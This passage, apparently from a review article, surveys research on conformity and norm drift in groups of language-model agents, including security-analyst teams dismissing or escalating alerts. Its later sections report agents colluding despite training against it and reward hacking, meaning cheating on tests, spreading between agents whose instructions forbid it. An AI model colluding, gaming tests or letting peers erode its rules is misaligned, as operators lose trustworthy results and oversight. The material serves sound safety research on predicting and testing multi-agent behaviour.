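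How far a model follows a majority depends heavily on its own prior preference, even in recent models. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, ten sentences that each had a missing word. Each model filled each gap 100 times, which showed which words it favoured and how strongly. It then chose between pairs of words, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. When both words were among the model's own frequent answers, reading that ten participants had picked the less favoured one raised that word's share of the model's choices by 49 percentage points on average, ranging from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rise was 30 points when the model had never produced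 the word but it meant much the same as the model's favourite, and zero when the word gave the sentence a largely different meaning.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could therefore lead a model far from its original answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this. If it works, it would cause norm drift that a test with one obviously wrong majority would miss.

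The number of peers also matters. In the same experiment, a single participant produced a shift of 22 points for frequent words, and the effect grew up to five participants and then hardly changed. De Marzo and colleagues' formula cannot reproduce this, because $m$ depends only on the proportion of peers who disagree, so it equals −1 whether an agent has one peer who disagrees or ten who all do. The formula was fitted to lists of 49 names, and for an agent that has seen only two or three colleagues act, $\beta$ would also have to depend on the number of colleagues.

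In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models, varying the number of peers and what the peers wrote. They took questions that a model had answered correctly alone and counted how often it switched to its peers' wrong answer. The questions came from MMLU (multiple choice on many subjects), GPQA (difficult science) and SimpleQA (recall of isolated facts).

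| What the peers did | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority faced one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four gave it with great certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four gave it with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

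Peers who gave reasons were about as persuasive as those who didn't, and peers who asserted certainty were less persuasive to at least 21 of the 23 models on every dataset. The type of question mattered far more. A model can often work out whether a multiple-choice answer is right, but it has no way to check a date it only partly remembers. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, conformity fell as the models' accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.92.

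Some of the switching is weaker evidence of peer influence than it seems, because a model that guessed the correct answer has little basis for keeping it. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had also kept against one wrong peer. Models still switched away from 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA when they faced four wrong peers.

Uncertain models may also give peers too much weight. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), nine models combined one piece of their own evidence with the verdicts of one to three advisers. The advisers were exactly as reliable as the model's own evidence, so each source deserved a weight of 1. When each source was right 67% or 70% of the time, the models gave too little weight to both their own evidence and the advisers. When each was right only 55% of the time, which is closer to the case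 of an ambiguous alert, they gave their own evidence a weight of 0.81 and the advisers more than 1.55.

Studies disagree about whether one dissenter reduces conformity. In Hussain and Nielbo's table, a correct dissenter reduces it on every dataset, much as Asch found with people. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) labelled the peers as members of the model's own group or of another, and found that the effect depended on the labels. Without labels, seven wrong peers swayed their 12 open-weight models an average of 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and to 21.4% when one member of the other group gave the correct answer. Even meaningless labels had an effect: a wrong majority from "Group Green" swayed a member of "Group Blue" only 4.2% of the time. Agents that sign their log entries with a team or model name may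 therefore influence one another differently from the anonymous agents in De Marzo and colleagues' groups.

Peers' earlier answers also matter. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 older models on reasoning questions with six peers. On average, five representative models abandoned 23.5% of their correct answers when the peers were wrong in a single round, and 31.3% when the peers were wrong after being right in earlier rounds. When the peers were right after being wrong in earlier rounds, the models abandoned 47.2% of their correct answers. Weng and colleagues also count this as conformity, but the models were moving away from the group. A curve that always rises with the majority's share cannot represent this distrust.

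Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found similar movement in eight small models that rated how likely a claim was, read one peer's message, and rated it again. Some models moved further from the peer's view, and the wording of the message changed the size of the shift. In simulations built from these measurements, populations of four of the eight models became confident in false claims regardless of the communication network, because small upward shifts in each exchange added up, much as a modest preference for writing did among the zoo visitors.

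Larger models are more independent in some studies and more conformist in others. Weng and colleagues found that independence rose with size within a model family. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation with size across 19 families, although more accurate models yielded less. De Marzo and colleagues found that the larger model in a family usually had the higher $\beta$, though the difference was pronounced in only one of three families. These results can all be true because a capable model can often answer a factual question correctly, which gives it grounds to resist the majority. A contested question has no correct answer, so the model's ability instead helps it read the list of opinions accurately.

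In Soffer and colleagues' tests, asking models to reason before answering halved conformity to an unlabelled wrong majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Hussain and Nielbo found that a prompt to reflect made models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers, but models that were wrong accepted correct answers from their peers 15.3 points less often. Only step-by-step reasoning improved both measures, and only on subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. An operator who simply tells the security team to ignore the majority may therefore stop good norms from spreading as well as bad ones.

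### Whether large groups stop agreeing

If the majority's influence weakened as groups grew, large populations might avoid lock-in because they could not reach agreement. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gave some support to this idea. It used the same procedure with meaningless labels, which left $\beta$ as the only parameter. For most models, $\beta$ fell as the list of names grew longer. The study estimated that full agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. It found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000.

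Full agreement is a demanding standard. An agent in an otherwise unanimous group dissents with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, so a group of $N$ has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time. This is fewer than one only if $\beta$ exceeds $\tfrac12\ln N$, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. A thousand agents with $\beta=2$ would almost never be unanimous, but about 98% of them would hold the same opinion. That is enough for a norm, so being larger than the critical sizes from 2024 does little to protect a group against norm drift.

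Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, estimated the group size at which $\beta$ falls to 1 and even a lasting majority disappears. It was about 900 agents for GPT-4o and 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek showed no such limit. GPT-4o's limit disappeared when Itkin added the totals for each opinion to the list, which suggests that the model had trouble finding a narrow majority in hundreds of lines. GPT-4o could also identify the more common opinion at every group size when asked only for that. It can apparently count the list when told to, but doesn't do so reliably when asked for its own opinion. A dashboard that displays "212 dismissed, 188 escalated" could therefore strengthen conformity in a large team.

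In the 2026 experiments with contested opinions, De Marzo and colleagues tested three models with lists for groups of 20 to 500. As group size increased, the majority's influence stayed level or rose slightly and the models' own leanings tended to weaken, so larger groups may be somewhat easier to lock into an opinion. Large groups also reached a consensus when agents met in pairs, in the naming games of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, and the direction of that consensus became more predictable as groups grew.

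Results are mixed when agents talk to one another instead of reading a list. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), four fifths of the agents in each discussion privately opposed a policy, and their instructions were to share their thoughts "while fitting in". Between 55% and 65% conformed, with no trend between 10 and 40 agents, but it is hard to know how many would have done so without that instruction. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of Qwen3 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50 that at least one of them had proposed at the start. No agent had a stake in the result. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%, and most failures were timeouts. Success required every agent to hold the same number and two thirds to vote to stop within 50 rounds, so a group could fail even if a large majority held the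 same number. With the larger of the two models, mentioning in the prompt that saboteurs might be present cut the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none.

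## When tests of isolated agents fail to predict the group

When agents respond to one another, a small difference between two judgements can become a large difference between two groups. Suppose each agent on the security team dismisses an alert with probability

$$r(m)=c+s\,m$$

where $m$ is the rate at which its colleagues dismiss that alert, $s$ is the slope of the response, and $c$ depends on the alert. The team is at rest when agents dismiss as often as their colleagues do. Then $m=c+sm$, so $m=c/(1-s)$. If another alert looks slightly more harmless and raises $c$ by $d$, the resting rate rises by

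$$\frac{d}{1-s}$$

Agents dismiss the more harmless alert more often by $d$. Their colleagues see this and widen the difference by $sd$, which leads to a further $s^2d$, and so on, for a total of $d/(1-s)$. A difference of 0.04 becomes 0.20 if $s=0.8$, but only 0.08 if $s=0.5$.

The formula fails when $s$ is 1 or more, because each round of extra dismissals is then at least as large as the one before. A group may then have two resting states, as De Marzo and colleagues found. Real response curves also bend, so a single slope describes them only near the resting point.

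$d$ must also be the difference between an agent's responses to the two alerts when its colleagues behave identically, which a test without colleagues may not measure. Suppose an agent averages its own judgement with its colleagues' behaviour, giving them a weight of $s$ and itself $1-s$. If its isolated judgements of the two alerts differ by $d$, its responses when colleagues behave identically differ by only $(1-s)d$, which the group magnifies back to $d$. Two models with the same isolated judgements and the same slope can therefore produce different groups if one adds its colleagues' influence to its own judgement and the other averages the two.

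A model's slope can also change with the number of neighbours. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) told models a neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, varied it, and measured how far the model's own opinion followed. With one neighbour, the slope ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With five, Claude's slope rose to 0.42 and GPT-5.5's rose from 0.18 to 0.67. Under the formula, GPT-5.5's increase means that a difference is multiplied by 3 instead of 1.2.

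### A bias that appears by the third encounter

A group can also favour one option when its members show no detectable preference in isolation. Ashery and colleagues use "collective bias" for a group's tendency to settle on one option more often than its members' separate preferences would suggest. They tested four models in the naming game with the letters Q and M. Across thousands of first choices by agents with empty memories, no model showed a statistically detectable preference for either letter. They then ran 40 groups of 24 agents for each model. With every model, one letter won more often than the other, whereas interchangeable letters should each have won about half the time.

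The bias in Llama 3.1 70B appeared in the third encounter. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. A preference had little room to show in the second encounter because the model is nearly certain of its next letter after one remembered round. By the third, some agents remembered two failed rounds, and the model treated the two letters differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. With every letter in that memory swapped, a neutral agent would choose Q 84.8% of the time, but Llama chose it 45.1% of the time.

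Equal first choices are therefore only a small part of neutrality. Let $h$ be a memory and $\bar h$ the same memory with the letters swapped. A model is neutral between Q and M only if

$$P(M\mid h)=P(Q\mid \bar h)$$

for every $h$. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can hold 1,365 different memories. The empty one is its own mirror image and the rest form 682 pairs, so full neutrality requires 683 equalities, of which a test with an empty memory checks one.

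The gap between 84.8% and 45.1% is far too large to come from a slight initial preference that the test missed and the groups magnified. With 10,000 samples, the test could miss a preference of about one percentage point. The gap also appears in the model's responses before any group has formed a convention.

Agents' first choices sometimes predict which convention the group settles on. When agents could pick any letter, they overwhelmingly started with A, and groups always settled on it. When the pool was ten letters without A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no detectable initial preference, but their groups still favoured particular letters.

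Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that such experiments show conventions forming at all. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, they gave 14 models the game's instructions and asked what the setup resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game in which the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many also predicted that the players would converge. The agents might therefore be reproducing behaviour described in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg add that the rule for updating an agent's vocabulary favours the last word that matched, which makes repetition trivial.

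Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the experiment, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked several models whether the game involved one other player or a population, and every response described a two-player game. An agent that followed the textbook advice for two players would keep using the first word that succeeded. Different pairs would settle on different words, so the population would never agree. The update rule can't explain collective bias either, because it treats all words alike.

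The reply is convincing on collective bias, since nothing in the literature on coordination games favours M over Q, and the favoured word differs between models. Barrie and Törnberg's objection is stronger as a warning about transfer, because a model that recognises a textbook game may behave differently when it is sorting alerts and recognises no game. If the aim is only to predict a group, it matters less whether a disposition came from training data, because the deployed model has had the same training.

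### How the number of agents changes the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), Ariel Flint and colleagues ran the two-word game on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model). They used eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman" or "straight" and "gay", and varied the group size. Quadir, who announced the results for City St George's, University of London, says the groups ranged from two agents to a million.

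Querying a language model for each choice of a million agents was impractical, so the researchers measured the model once and simulated the group from those measurements.

1. They listed all 1,365 memories an agent can hold. Each remembered encounter has four possible forms (two choices by the agent times two by its partner), and an agent remembers at most five, so the total is $1+4+16+64+256+1{,}024$.
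2. They wrote each memory into the game's prompt and read the model's scores, $w_1$ and $w_2$, for the two words at the point where the answer begins.
3. They converted the scores into the probability of choosing the first word, $q=e^{w_1/T}/(e^{w_1/T}+e^{w_2/T})$, where $T$ is the sampling temperature, which they set at 0.5.
4. They stored these probabilities in a table. In the simulation, two random agents each look up their current memory, draw a word with the stored probability, and add the encounter to their memories.

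A run ended when 98% of the last $3N$ encounters had been matches, where $N$ is the number of agents, or after 1,000 rounds. Simulated groups closely resembled groups in which the model itself made every choice.

The results departed from the agents' first choices in three ways. Some groups amplified a slight initial preference, so the favoured word won far more often than that preference would suggest. Others developed a preference where agents had none at first, as with Q and M. Others settled on the word that agents had initially disfavoured. The classic naming game, with agents that have a fixed bias, produces only amplification. Groups of language models can also create or reverse a preference because an agent's leaning changes with what it remembers.

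The agents' first choices were a poor guide to the word their group would settle on. All four models at first chose "her" and "his" almost equally often, but groups of QwQ and Phi settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". In groups of 24, Llama agents nearly always ended on the same word for a given pair, while GPT-4o groups showed only a mild collective bias.

Group size had the clearest effect on Llama's choice between "straight" and "gay". A single agent favoured "straight", and so did groups of up to five. From six agents upward, groups more often settled on "gay". In a very small group, the first few choices, made with empty or nearly empty memories, decide the outcome. In a larger group, agents meet partners with different habits and accumulate mixed memories before the group settles on a word. The model's responses to those mixed memories then affect the outcome more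 than its first choice does. Tests of one agent and of a group of four would therefore have wrongly predicted "straight" for a group of twenty.

Larger groups were also more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of the runs that reached agreement in groups of three, 72.0% in groups of ten, 98.1% in groups of 100 and practically all in groups of 1,000. The group size beyond which every agreement fell on the same word was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but around 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

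To explain this certainty, Flint and colleagues wrote down a mean-field model that follows the share $x_k$ of agents holding each memory $k$:

$$\dot x_k=\sum_{i,j}P_{ij\to k}\,x_i\,x_j-x_k$$

$\dot x_k$ is the rate at which that share changes, and $P_{ij\to k}$ is the probability that an agent with memory $i$ ends up with memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$. The sum counts agents that arrive at memory $k$, and the last term counts those that leave it. This equation tracks 1,365 shares because the order of past encounters affects the next choice, whereas De Marzo and colleagues' equation needs only the balance of opinion. In an infinitely large group, chance averages out and the equation determines the whole path from empty memories to the final state. In a small group, chance can lead the agents to settle on the other word instead.

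For most models and word pairs, either both words are stable as a consensus or only the stronger one is. Where both are stable, the outcome is "certain" only if the agents start with empty memories. A large group that already agreed on the weaker word should keep it. Results for fresh groups would therefore be a poor guide for an operator who adds agents to a team with settled habits. Large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree at all on two pairs, "old" and "young" and "less" and "more".

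These findings held when the researchers changed the payoffs, memory length and temperature. When agents could give a short reason with each word, groups still developed new preferences that were stronger in larger groups, though the researchers have not established whether reversals still occur in that version. All agents in a group ran on the same model, and any agent could interact with any other. The model also had to choose a word before explaining itself, and current models that reason first might have quite different tables of probabilities.

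### The security alerts

Magistrali and Shani made the comparison in a setting closer to real work. Their agents are 12 copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, acting as security analysts. Each round has 12 random pairs, so each agent decides twice on average. Both members of a pair see the same alert and choose to escalate or dismiss it without seeing the other's choice. Each agent then records both decisions in a memory with five slots. The prompt awards the same points for matching as in the naming game, but it also tells agents to escalate when there is material uncertainty, and these two aims may conflict.

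A group handles one of six alerts throughout a run. The table shows how often an agent with no partner and no history dismisses each alert.

| Evidence in the alert | Dismissals by an isolated agent |
| --- | --- |
| The logs are incomplete and nothing suggests an innocent cause | 1% |
| An approved vendor and a maintenance window, but the ticket doesn't list the destination | 3% |
| Everything matches the ticket, but one non-critical log line is missing | 39% |
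| The same, except that the missing line has arrived and matches | 34% |
| All logs agree, and the rule behind the alert often fires without cause | 65% |
| A documented software fault, and the records show that no transfer took place | 89% |

For the clearest alerts at both ends, groups stayed close to the choice that an isolated agent already preferred. The two alerts about the missing log line had a different result. After 15 rounds with no adversaries, groups dismissed the alert with the line still missing about 26% of the time and the alert with the line restored about 54% of the time, a gap of 28 percentage points. Isolated agents had dismissed the alert with the line still missing more often, by 4 points.

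The amplification formula cannot explain this. Magistrali and Shani estimated a slope of 0.47 near the second alert's resting point, which would turn 4 points into 8. The formula also cannot reverse the order of two alerts. The agents' response to their colleagues' decisions must have depended on which alert they were reading.

Agents' behavior with an empty memory was also a poor guide to their behavior with a typical one. In a group that dismisses a quarter of the time, an agent will usually remember one or two dismissals out of five, so its memory shows that most colleagues escalated. An empty memory contains no evidence about them. Agents with one dismissal in memory dismissed the alert with the missing line 22% of the time. With an empty memory, the model would dismiss it about 36% of the time at the temperature and option order used in the groups.

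The claim that isolated agents judge the two alerts alike needs qualification, because the 39% and 34% are averages over two versions of the prompt. When "dismiss" came first, the isolated agent dismissed both alerts 37% of the time. When "escalate" came first, as it did in every group, the figures were 40% and 32%. At the groups' lower temperature, they become about 36% and 25%, a gap of 11 points. Under the groups' conditions, then, the isolated agent is less likely to dismiss the alert with the restored log line, even though that line is a reason to worry less. The groups' ordering is more sensible.

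When each agent also saw its partner's one-sentence reason, groups dismissed the alert with the missing line 43% of the time instead of 26%, and the difference between the two alerts almost disappeared. Doubling the group to 24 agents changed the average dismissal rate by no more than one percentage point. This need not contradict the results for word pairs, where a group must end on one of two words and its size affects how often chance decides between them. When a group has a single resting point, adding agents mainly reduces the fluctuations around it.

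To test single agents more thoroughly, Magistrali and Shani put invented histories in the prompt, varying how many partners had dismissed the alert, when they had done so, and what the agent itself had done. They then simulated a group of 12 agents that responded in the measured way. For the alert with the restored line, the simulation gave a dismissal rate of roughly 72%, 18 points above the group's actual 54%. The reason is not known, but feedback within the group magnifies measurement errors. With a slope of 0.47, an error of about ten points in the agents' predicted responses would be enough to produce the whole difference.

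The same approach worked well for an alert with an explicit rule against dismissing it if a required audit record was missing. Alone, the model broke the rule less than 0.2% of the time, and it correctly dismissed the alert about 97% of the time when all the records were present. In a group, it broke the rule 1.1% of the time. When six of the twelve agents always dismissed the alert without giving reasons, the rate among the other six stayed at 1.1%, as the single-agent predictor had forecast. The result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because any method that predicted "almost never" would have passed. The error rate in the group was at least five times the rate for the model alone, which could matter to a team that handles thousands of alerts a day.

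All the group results come from one small model. Magistrali and Shani also tried Qwen, Phi and Gemma models, but these were almost certain about nearly every alert in isolation, so the researchers didn't test them in groups. That certainty doesn't show that those models would resist influence from other agents.

### What "misalignment" means in these studies

Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean a mismatch between what agents prefer individually and what their group settles on, which they distinguish from a conflict with human values. A group can be misaligned in this sense without doing anything harmful. For example, settling on "his" is no worse than settling on "her". De Marzo and colleagues use a different baseline, measuring departure from the side a group would reach if it started evenly split. Magistrali and Shani say that dismissal, the choice adversaries promote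 in their main experiments, isn't objectively unsafe for the ambiguous alerts.

Only the explicit rule about audit records fixes a right answer, and the groups nearly always gave it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that tests of isolated agents can fail to predict what a group will do, but much weaker evidence that groups of safe agents become dangerous. The failure to predict still matters for safety, because an operator who can't predict what a team will do can't rule out harm.

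### Which test is enough

A tester can examine a model alone, with invented peer histories in its prompt, or in a population of real agents. Each method requires more resources than the one before, and each is sufficient under different conditions.

| Test | Conditions under which it is enough |
| --- | --- |
| No peers | Peers' behaviour hardly affects the decision, or the agent will never see any |
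| Invented peer histories | The histories cover those that agents will meet, in the same form; the tester can simulate who meets whom; and the simulation agrees with at least one real group |
| A real population | Its model, prompts, memories, contacts and starting state match the deployed system, and the tester repeats the runs and varies the group's size |

Testing an agent without peers doesn't show whether peers would change its behavior. In an example from Yang, models asked alone what percentage of the Earth's surface is water answer about 71. Groups of Qwen 3.7 Max ended near that value whether their opinions started around 15 or around 90, while groups of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept their starting average. The isolated answer predicted the Qwen groups' final opinions almost perfectly but gave no information about where the other two would end.

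The clearest alerts suggest that a model's confident answer in isolation is some reassurance, but De Marzo and colleagues' equation allows even a strongly preferred option to lose if the majority's influence is strong enough. The easiest safeguard is to also test the model with a few invented histories in which every peer makes the wrong choice. If its answer barely changes, testing it alone is probably adequate for that decision.

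Invented histories can work well. Flint and colleagues' simulations relied entirely on them, because a single model supplied every probability in the table. The simulations succeeded in a closed game, where the researchers could measure the response to every possible memory. Agents that exchange free text have too many possible histories to test them all, so the tester must choose a sample and may miss histories that matter.

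The form of the histories also matters. Yang had groups of six agents discuss a question in writing. Claude and GPT-5.5 agents ended up within a few points of one another, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents stayed far apart. Predictions based on slopes measured with a single neighbour's number would have been the reverse, because DeepSeek had the highest slope and Claude and GPT-5.5 the lowest. Yang then measured how far one agent moved after reading the written opinions of a whole group. This measure correctly separated the models that converged from those that did not, and across 16 models its correlation with the final spread of opinion was −0.70. The peers in this test were still invented, but they resembled those the agent would later meet.

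Testers who run a real population don't have to guess the agents' histories, because the agents produce them, but a single run can still mislead. In groups of ten GPT-4o agents, "White" won 28% of the time, so a single run had more than a one in four chance of showing the less likely outcome. Even 40 runs would leave an uncertainty of about 14 percentage points either way. Repeating the test at one group size won't reveal a reversal that begins at another, which is why Baronchelli, quoted by Quadir, advises testers to "sweep the range" of sizes. For a team that will run for months, the starting state is also worth varying. A tester can start some groups with empty memories, some with a log full of escalations and some with a log full of dismissals, and see whether they end up behaving the same way.

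## How norms move without an organised minority

A team's norm can shift without anyone trying to change it. Chance alone can shift it, especially in a small team. Agents may also copy behaviour they see others gain from, and operators may change a team's habits by keeping some agents and replacing others. These causes often act together, but each leaves a different pattern in the records.

### Chance

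Suppose the agents on the security team are unbiased copiers, each repeating one random decision from the round before. If a share $p$ of those decisions were escalations, the expected share stays at $p$, but the actual share will usually differ a little, just as ten tosses of a fair coin often don't give five heads. With $N$ agents, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

Sampling drift, one of several possible causes of norm drift, is a chance change in the share of agents following a norm. If each agent in an evenly split population copies a randomly chosen agent, the standard deviation of that share after one round is 0.16 for 10 agents and 0.016 for 1,000. The team of ten has about a one in three chance of moving to 30% or less, or to 70% or more, in that round.

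The deviations accumulate because each round copies the previous one and nothing pulls the share back to where it began. The share changes at random until it reaches 0% or 100%, then stays there because no other behaviour is left to copy. From an even split, this takes about $1.4N$ rounds on average for $N$ agents, or 14 rounds for 10 agents and 1,400 for 1,000. The expected share never changes, so a behaviour's chance of taking over equals its starting share. If 30% of the team dismisses the alert at first, dismissal takes over 30% of the time.

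Conformity speeds this up because it enlarges any lead that chance creates. In Boyd and Richerson's equation with $D=0.3$, if 1,000 agents are split 51.6% to 48.4% between two norms, the majority grows to 90% in fewer than 30 rounds.

Tanaka (2026) applied this idea to language models in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* and called the process "memetic drift". In Tanaka's model, each agent holds a probability for every possible label. A random speaker draws one label from its probabilities and says it, and a random listener then moves its own probabilities a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards that label. Suppose every agent starts at 50% for each of two labels. The first speaker still has to say one of them, and the listener takes it as evidence and becomes slightly more likely to repeat it. Over many such exchanges, an arbitrary draw can grow into a convention. If agents could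 pass on their probabilities instead of a single label, they would all stay at 50%.

The model predicts that the number of interactions a group of $N$ agents needs to reach consensus grows with $N^2$, so the number per agent grows with $N$. The classic naming game needs only about $\sqrt N$ interactions per agent, because deleting competing words favours the more common one. Tanaka tested the prediction on groups of 2 to 32 agents running on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5, with three meaningless labels and no reward for matching. Consensus times were close to the predicted $N^2$ growth. However, Tanaka did only five runs per group size, stopped each run after 30 rounds, and left out runs that had not reached consensus by then, so the slowest runs of the larger groups may be missing.

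Group size matters even more when agents have a slight leaning. If $h$ is a small bias in what speakers say, the favoured label wins from an even start with a probability of about

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-Nh/\alpha}}$$

Chance dominates when $N$ is well below $\alpha/h$, and the bias dominates when $N$ is well above it. If $h=0.02$, an undecided speaker says the favoured label 50.5% of the time. With $\alpha=0.2$, that label wins 73% of the time in a group of 10 and almost always in a group of 100. Tanaka saw this pattern when GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied between runs with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* also finds that larger groups settle more predictably.

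The outcome is more random when agents react more strongly to each message (a higher $\alpha$) and less random when each message contains several sampled labels. In groups of four GPT-4o agents, early drift fell roughly in proportion to the number of labels per message. By the same reasoning, norms should drift less if a security log records "I would escalate this six times in ten" than if it records only verdicts.

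*Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a later version of the work, adds a choice between municipal budget plans with neutral code names. When several options are defensible, *memetic drift* makes agreement harder to interpret, because a unanimous group may have pooled its members' reasoning or amplified one early random choice.

If chance is responsible, identical teams will end up with different norms, and each norm will win in a fraction of teams roughly equal to its starting share. An operator usually has only one team's history, so it is more useful to look at how far a norm's share moves in each round. For 10 agents copying independently, a jump from 50% to 70% in one round is 1.3 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. For 1,000 agents, the same jump is 12.6 standard deviations, which rules chance out. This test assumes that the agents sample independently. If a thousand agents all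 read the same five log entries, they share the same sampling error, and the norm's share can swing about as much as it would in a team of five.

Testing a single agent can at best give the odds of each norm winning. The test uses invented histories to estimate the agent's bias and to check that it copies norms roughly in proportion to how often it sees them. Even this is hard for large groups, because they amplify biases so small that measuring them takes many samples. For example, estimating a 50.5% preference to within half a percentage point takes nearly 40,000 samples.

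### Copying what pays

Agents may take up a behaviour their training discouraged if they see that it brings rewards. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight agents that chose whether to collude in each of three rounds. Each agent started with one unit of capital. In the paper's example, colluders gain 20% if enough agents collude and lose 20% if too few do, while agents that stay out keep what they have. After each round, every agent saw all the choices and results.

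The agents ran on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, either as released or after training against collusion. One training method, DPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The other, GRPO, had the model produce several answers and reinforced the ones that scored best. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of agents using the released model colluded in the first round, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO.

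Whether collusion then rose or fell depended mainly on how many agents had to collude for it to succeed. When two or four were enough, it rose over the rounds, including among trained agents. When six or eight were needed, it fell, often to nearly zero.

The payoffs explain much of this. An agent that maximises its expected capital should collude once success is more likely than not. If each of the seven others colludes independently with the same probability, that probability has to exceed 9% when success takes two colluders, 36% when it takes four, 64% when it takes six and 91% when it takes eight. Beyond the relevant threshold, each new colluder makes colluding safer for the rest.

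Training lowered the odds of a first success. If agents chose independently at the measured rates, four or more of the eight would collude in the first round about 98% of the time without training, 78% after DPO and 31% after GRPO. In the one run that Han and colleagues trace in detail, training offered little protection after the first success. Five of the GRPO-trained agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third, and some explained their switch by citing the previous round's count.

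The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. They match 43, 32 and 20 choices out of 56, and a single run in each of the paper's seven scenarios would give 56 choices. In the traced run, "colluding" meant sharing information instead of keeping it, and the agents discussed risk, not whether sharing was allowed. The experiment therefore shows agents acting against a trained preference, which may be easier to bring about than getting them to break an explicit rule. Success and popularity also rose together, so the experiment can't show whether agents copied what was successful or what was common.

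Training held up better in another of Han and colleagues' games, where two sides bargained over a number for six rounds. Untrained Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini agents increasingly moved the number against their own side's interest, but DPO-trained agents rarely did.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studies behaviour closer to rule-breaking. Reward hacking means collecting a reward without doing the task properly, here by cheating on tests. Cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour through networks of 256 agents, even though every agent's instructions forbade it and every agent used a released model with fixed weights. The agents could see in the shared record that a teammate had cheated and that the cheat had been accepted. In Bicchieri's terms, such a record could support expectations about both what others do and what they approve of. How often a first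 cheat arises in deployed teams is unknown.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats this kind of spread as an epidemic, with separate rates for spontaneous first violations, adoption by agents exposed to them, and recovery when agents notice their mistakes. Separating the rates is useful because an adoption rate that seems reassuringly low in a test can still be high enough for a practice to spread. Suppose 20 other agents read each violation before someone corrects it. If 4% of them copy it, each violation leads to 0.8 new ones on average and the practice dies out, but at 6% it leads to 1.2 and the practice can spread.

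If agents copy behaviour that succeeds, the records should show them changing their own behaviour after they see a violation succeed, and less often after they see one fail. Early results should also matter a great deal, so similar teams should diverge after a lucky or unlucky first attempt. Chance alone would produce no link between a behaviour's rewards and how often others copy it. To separate the effect of reward from that of popularity, an investigator can look for rare behaviours that were well rewarded or common ones that were poorly rewarded.

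A test with an empty history will miss this route, but a tester can put the same violation into an agent's history twice, once with a reward and once with a penalty, and compare the responses. An agent's own rewards can have a similar effect. Han and colleagues gave single agents easy mathematics problems, which usually didn't require a coding tool, followed by hard ones. After five easy problems, the GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems, compared with 57.3% when it saw no easy problems first. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

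### Selection across generations

Selection can change a team even if no agent changes its behaviour. For example, an operator might retire the worst-performing agents and create new ones from the prompts of the best. The weights stay the same, so the change is still norm drift.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025) describes an early experiment using a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and its partner receives twice that amount. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent does better by giving nothing. Twelve agents wrote strategies and played 12 rounds. Donors could see how much their partner had given before, and to whom. The richest six survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Each model had five runs of ten generations.

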